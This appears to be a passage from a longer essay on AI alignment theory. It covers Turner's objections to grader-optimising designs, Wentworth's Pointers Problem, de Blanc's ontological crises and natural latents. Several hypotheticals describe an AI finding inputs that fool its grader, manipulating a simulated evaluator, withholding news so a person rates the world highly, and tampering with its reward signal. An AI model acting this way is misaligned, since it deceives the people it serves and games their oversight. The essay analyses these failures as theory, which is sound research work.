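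Alex Turner, who argued that reward is not what trained agents want, also argues against two designs for AI systems. In one, the system searches for the plan that a grader would rate highest. In the other, it searches for the best of all possible plans according to a fixed utility function. He objects that both designs give the system an incentive to find inputs that the evaluation gets wrong. For example, if the grader is a simulation of a person, the highest-rated plan may be one that manipulates the simulated person. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader without such weaknesses.

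He thinks the trouble comes from these designs and that agents in general can avoid it. Someone who wants a million dollars could probably find a way to convince themselves they already had it, but they have no reason to look for one, since it wouldn't get them the money. People mostly think of plans like those that have worked before, compare a few and choose one.

Critics reply that an AI system will lose to competitors that search more than it does. Turner answers that an exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent has to guard against being misled by the same plans it is working to find. He is probably right that an agent can succeed without considering every possible plan. But the most successful agents may not search narrowly enough to avoid misleading plans, since a wider search also finds plans that really are better.

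Another critic imagined an agent that had learned to value both diamonds and fake diamonds, because its training never separated them. It could search carefully, avoid fooling itself and still fill the world with fakes, and by its own standard nothing would have gone wrong. Turner's advice can help an agent pursue what it values, but the designers needed this one to have different values.

### Valuing what is only in the model

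*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by John Wentworth, raises a difficulty that would remain even if the agent's search were perfectly safe. People's values are about the real world, but people can express them only in terms of their own models of the world, which may be wrong.

Wentworth uses a standard formula from decision theory, in which an agent takes whichever action *a* gives the highest value of

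E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)].

Here *X* stands for all the variables in the agent's world model, and *u* gives the utility of each way they might turn out. E is the average utility over those possibilities, with each weighted by the probability the model gives it if the agent does *a*. Most of the variables are latent, including trees, cars and other people's happiness.

Under the formula, people can value the happiness of someone they will never meet or think about. Suppose *u* is the sum of everybody's happiness and a decision affects only one neighbour. The person deciding needs to compare only the neighbour's happiness under each option, because everyone else's is the same either way. A stranger in Mumbai can therefore matter to them without entering their thoughts, but an observer could not learn from their choices how much the stranger matters.

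Like Parfit after his train journey, people may never find out whether they got what they wanted. Wentworth gives the example of paying to have his name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft and never learning that someone removed it just before the launch. The formula doesn't require anyone to learn the actual utility.

The divergence can arise when someone else tries to help a person get what they value. Suppose an AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the news ignores. The person sees nothing unusual in the pictures and ranks that world highly, but gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The system could conclude that people mind genocide only when they hear about it, and keep the news from them. It would then optimise the person's estimate of how good the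 world is, although the person cares about the victims.

Asking the person to rank the system's possible *actions* would avoid the misleading pictures. But few people could predict all the consequences of a powerful system's actions, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. For example, a medieval farmer could not have given a useful opinion on genetic engineering.

The helper could instead work out what the person's latent variables refer to and aim for that, but some refer to nothing. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy and not just to seem so, and there are no ghosts. Wentworth concludes that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask whether values are satisfied outside the model that defines them. That seems too strong. A wish that there be happy ghosts is unfulfilled, just as a wish to own a unicorn is, but a wish that no ghost should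 suffer is fulfilled, because there are none. The person may never have decided which of these they wanted, and because ghosts don't exist, no facts about them can settle it.

The helper still has a problem, because it will make the person's mistakes if it uses their model of the world, while a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

### Helping someone who believes in ghosts

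A review published with *The Pointers Problem* credits Abram Demski with one solution, which is for the helper to adopt the person's *prior* (the probabilities they started with before seeing the evidence) as well as their utility function. The reviewer adds that people's pictures of the world change as they learn, so it is better to think of a person's model as a range of hypotheses, with the utility function defined for all of them.

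Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a ghost lives in the attic. Heating the attic would lower utility by 1 unit, and a warm ghost would add 20. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so they should heat the attic. A helper with the same prior then gathers evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if there is no ghost. The probability of a ghost falls to about 0.004 percent and the expected benefit to less than 0.001, so the helper turns the heating off. The helper can decide this without finding anything in the real world that the word "ghost" refers to.

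The reviewer asks how a helper that shares a person's utility function and prior can do better than the person, who already acts sensibly. The suggested answer is that the helper has different sources of information and more computing power. The case is harder when the person's prior leaves out the truth. The medieval farmer gave no probability to any hypothesis about genes, and evidence can't raise a probability of zero. The helper would first have to extend the farmer's model, and the farmer's prior doesn't determine how to do that.

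Others in the discussion thought that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside, because people may also have preferences about the method. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might be glad to save on heating the attic, or might want to keep it warm in memory of a grandmother who used to do so.

Critics also said that the essay conflates working out what a concept refers to with getting an agent to value it. An alien might learn from talking with people exactly what they mean by happiness, and still not care at all whether they are happy. Wentworth's side accepted this distinction, but maintained that nobody can direct an agent towards a thing until there is something in the world, or in the agent's model, to direct it towards.

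### When the old concepts no longer fit

An agent can face the same problem alone if it revises its own concepts. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the set of states and objects in an agent's model its *ontology*. His example is a machine that models the world using only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. Until it translates its goal into the terms of the new model, it can't determine which of that model's states are good.

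An agent could avoid this problem by valuing only its observations, since its senses can stay the same even as its theories change. But de Blanc objects that any reward signal is "only a proxy" for the changes that the agent's builders want, and that the agent might manipulate it. The parent in the kitchen faces the same trade-off. A parent who values only quiet will never have to rethink what quiet is, but has a reason to switch off the monitor. A parent who values the child's wellbeing has no such reason, but may need to revise that goal as they learn more about children.

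de Blanc suggests a method of translation and tries it on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

The method matches each new place with one or more old ones, so that the agent can use either model to predict the results of moves in the other, and what it will see, as accurately as possible. The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places it matches. The table shows the result, with a second goal added for comparison:

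| New place, from the left | Matching old place | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the second place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the agent's actual goal, the result is that it should go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second goal translates less neatly. An agent that wanted to be in the second place now assigns half the full value to the middle of the corridor, although it never wanted to be half in the second place. Its old utility function doesn't specify what was good about being there.

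de Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Even in the corridor, his program sometimes settled on worse matches, and the one in the table was the best of ten runs.

People often manage such changes without any method. A physician in 1600 might have wanted to balance a child's four humours, the fluids then thought to govern health. Few physicians who learned that the humours don't exist would have stopped wanting the child to be well. They could give up the idea of humours easily because they had wanted the balance as a description of health or as a means to it. A physician who valued balanced humours for their own sake would be as badly off as the person who cares about ghosts. As with Roxane's letters, it helps to have a second way of identifying what one values.

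### Patterns that any good model would contain

*The Pointers Problem* also suggests a hopeful but incomplete reply. Trees occur all over the world, and examining one tells an observer a good deal about others. An alien that thinks completely differently could notice this, because it would help the alien make predictions. If most of what people value is like trees and not like ghosts, a helper with a better model of the world will usually have those things in its model.

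In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell made this idea precise with *natural latents*. They assume that two agents predict the same observations with the same probabilities but may explain them with different latent variables, and they ask when one agent can be sure of finding its own variable in the other's model. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Once an agent knows its value, the parts of the data give no further information about each other, and an agent can work out its value from any one part.

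Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The first batch helps predict the second only by showing which way the coin is biased, so someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. Either batch alone is also enough to identify the bias almost with certainty, so the bias meets both conditions.

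Suppose a second agent has no concept of bias and thinks about how the metal bends. If its concept accounts for everything the two batches have in common, it must contain enough information to recover the bias, because both batches share it. Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general. Their result also holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met, which matters because real data rarely meet them exactly.

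The conditions exclude a lot. With two single flips instead of two batches, neither flip reveals the bias, so the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which is a strong assumption. Someone who expects to hear footsteps in the attic doesn't make the same predictions as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where translation is hardest.

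It also isn't clear how many of the things people value meet the conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay published on LessWrong in June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The essay proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet work through any of them.

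Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested harder concepts. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so a creature that never sat down might have no use for the concept of a chair. Honesty may be harder still. Someone who puts out poisoned bait for ants deceives them, but most people wouldn't call this dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. One reader worried that a superintelligent AI might think about people in the same way. Another thought that calling something dishonest partly means condemning it. If so, an agent that doesn't share people's disapproval could predict everything they do and still have no reason to group actions the way they do.

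The defenders' best answer is that concepts like these still help to predict how people behave. An alien anthropologist with no interest in sitting would notice that people make chairs, buy them and complain about them, and would probably find the concept of a chair useful. The same may be true of honesty, since people react strongly to lies. But the anthropologist would then have a concept of what *people call* honest. If people's judgements are sometimes wrong by their own standards, an agent that aimed for whatever they call honest would be using their approval as a proxy for honesty.

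The child upstairs has some features of each kind. An infection affects her temperature, appetite and sleep, so two good models of her would probably both include it. Her wellbeing may also depend on whether she is comforted every time she cries or learns to settle by herself. Two observers could agree on exactly how she would behave in either case and still disagree about which is better for her.
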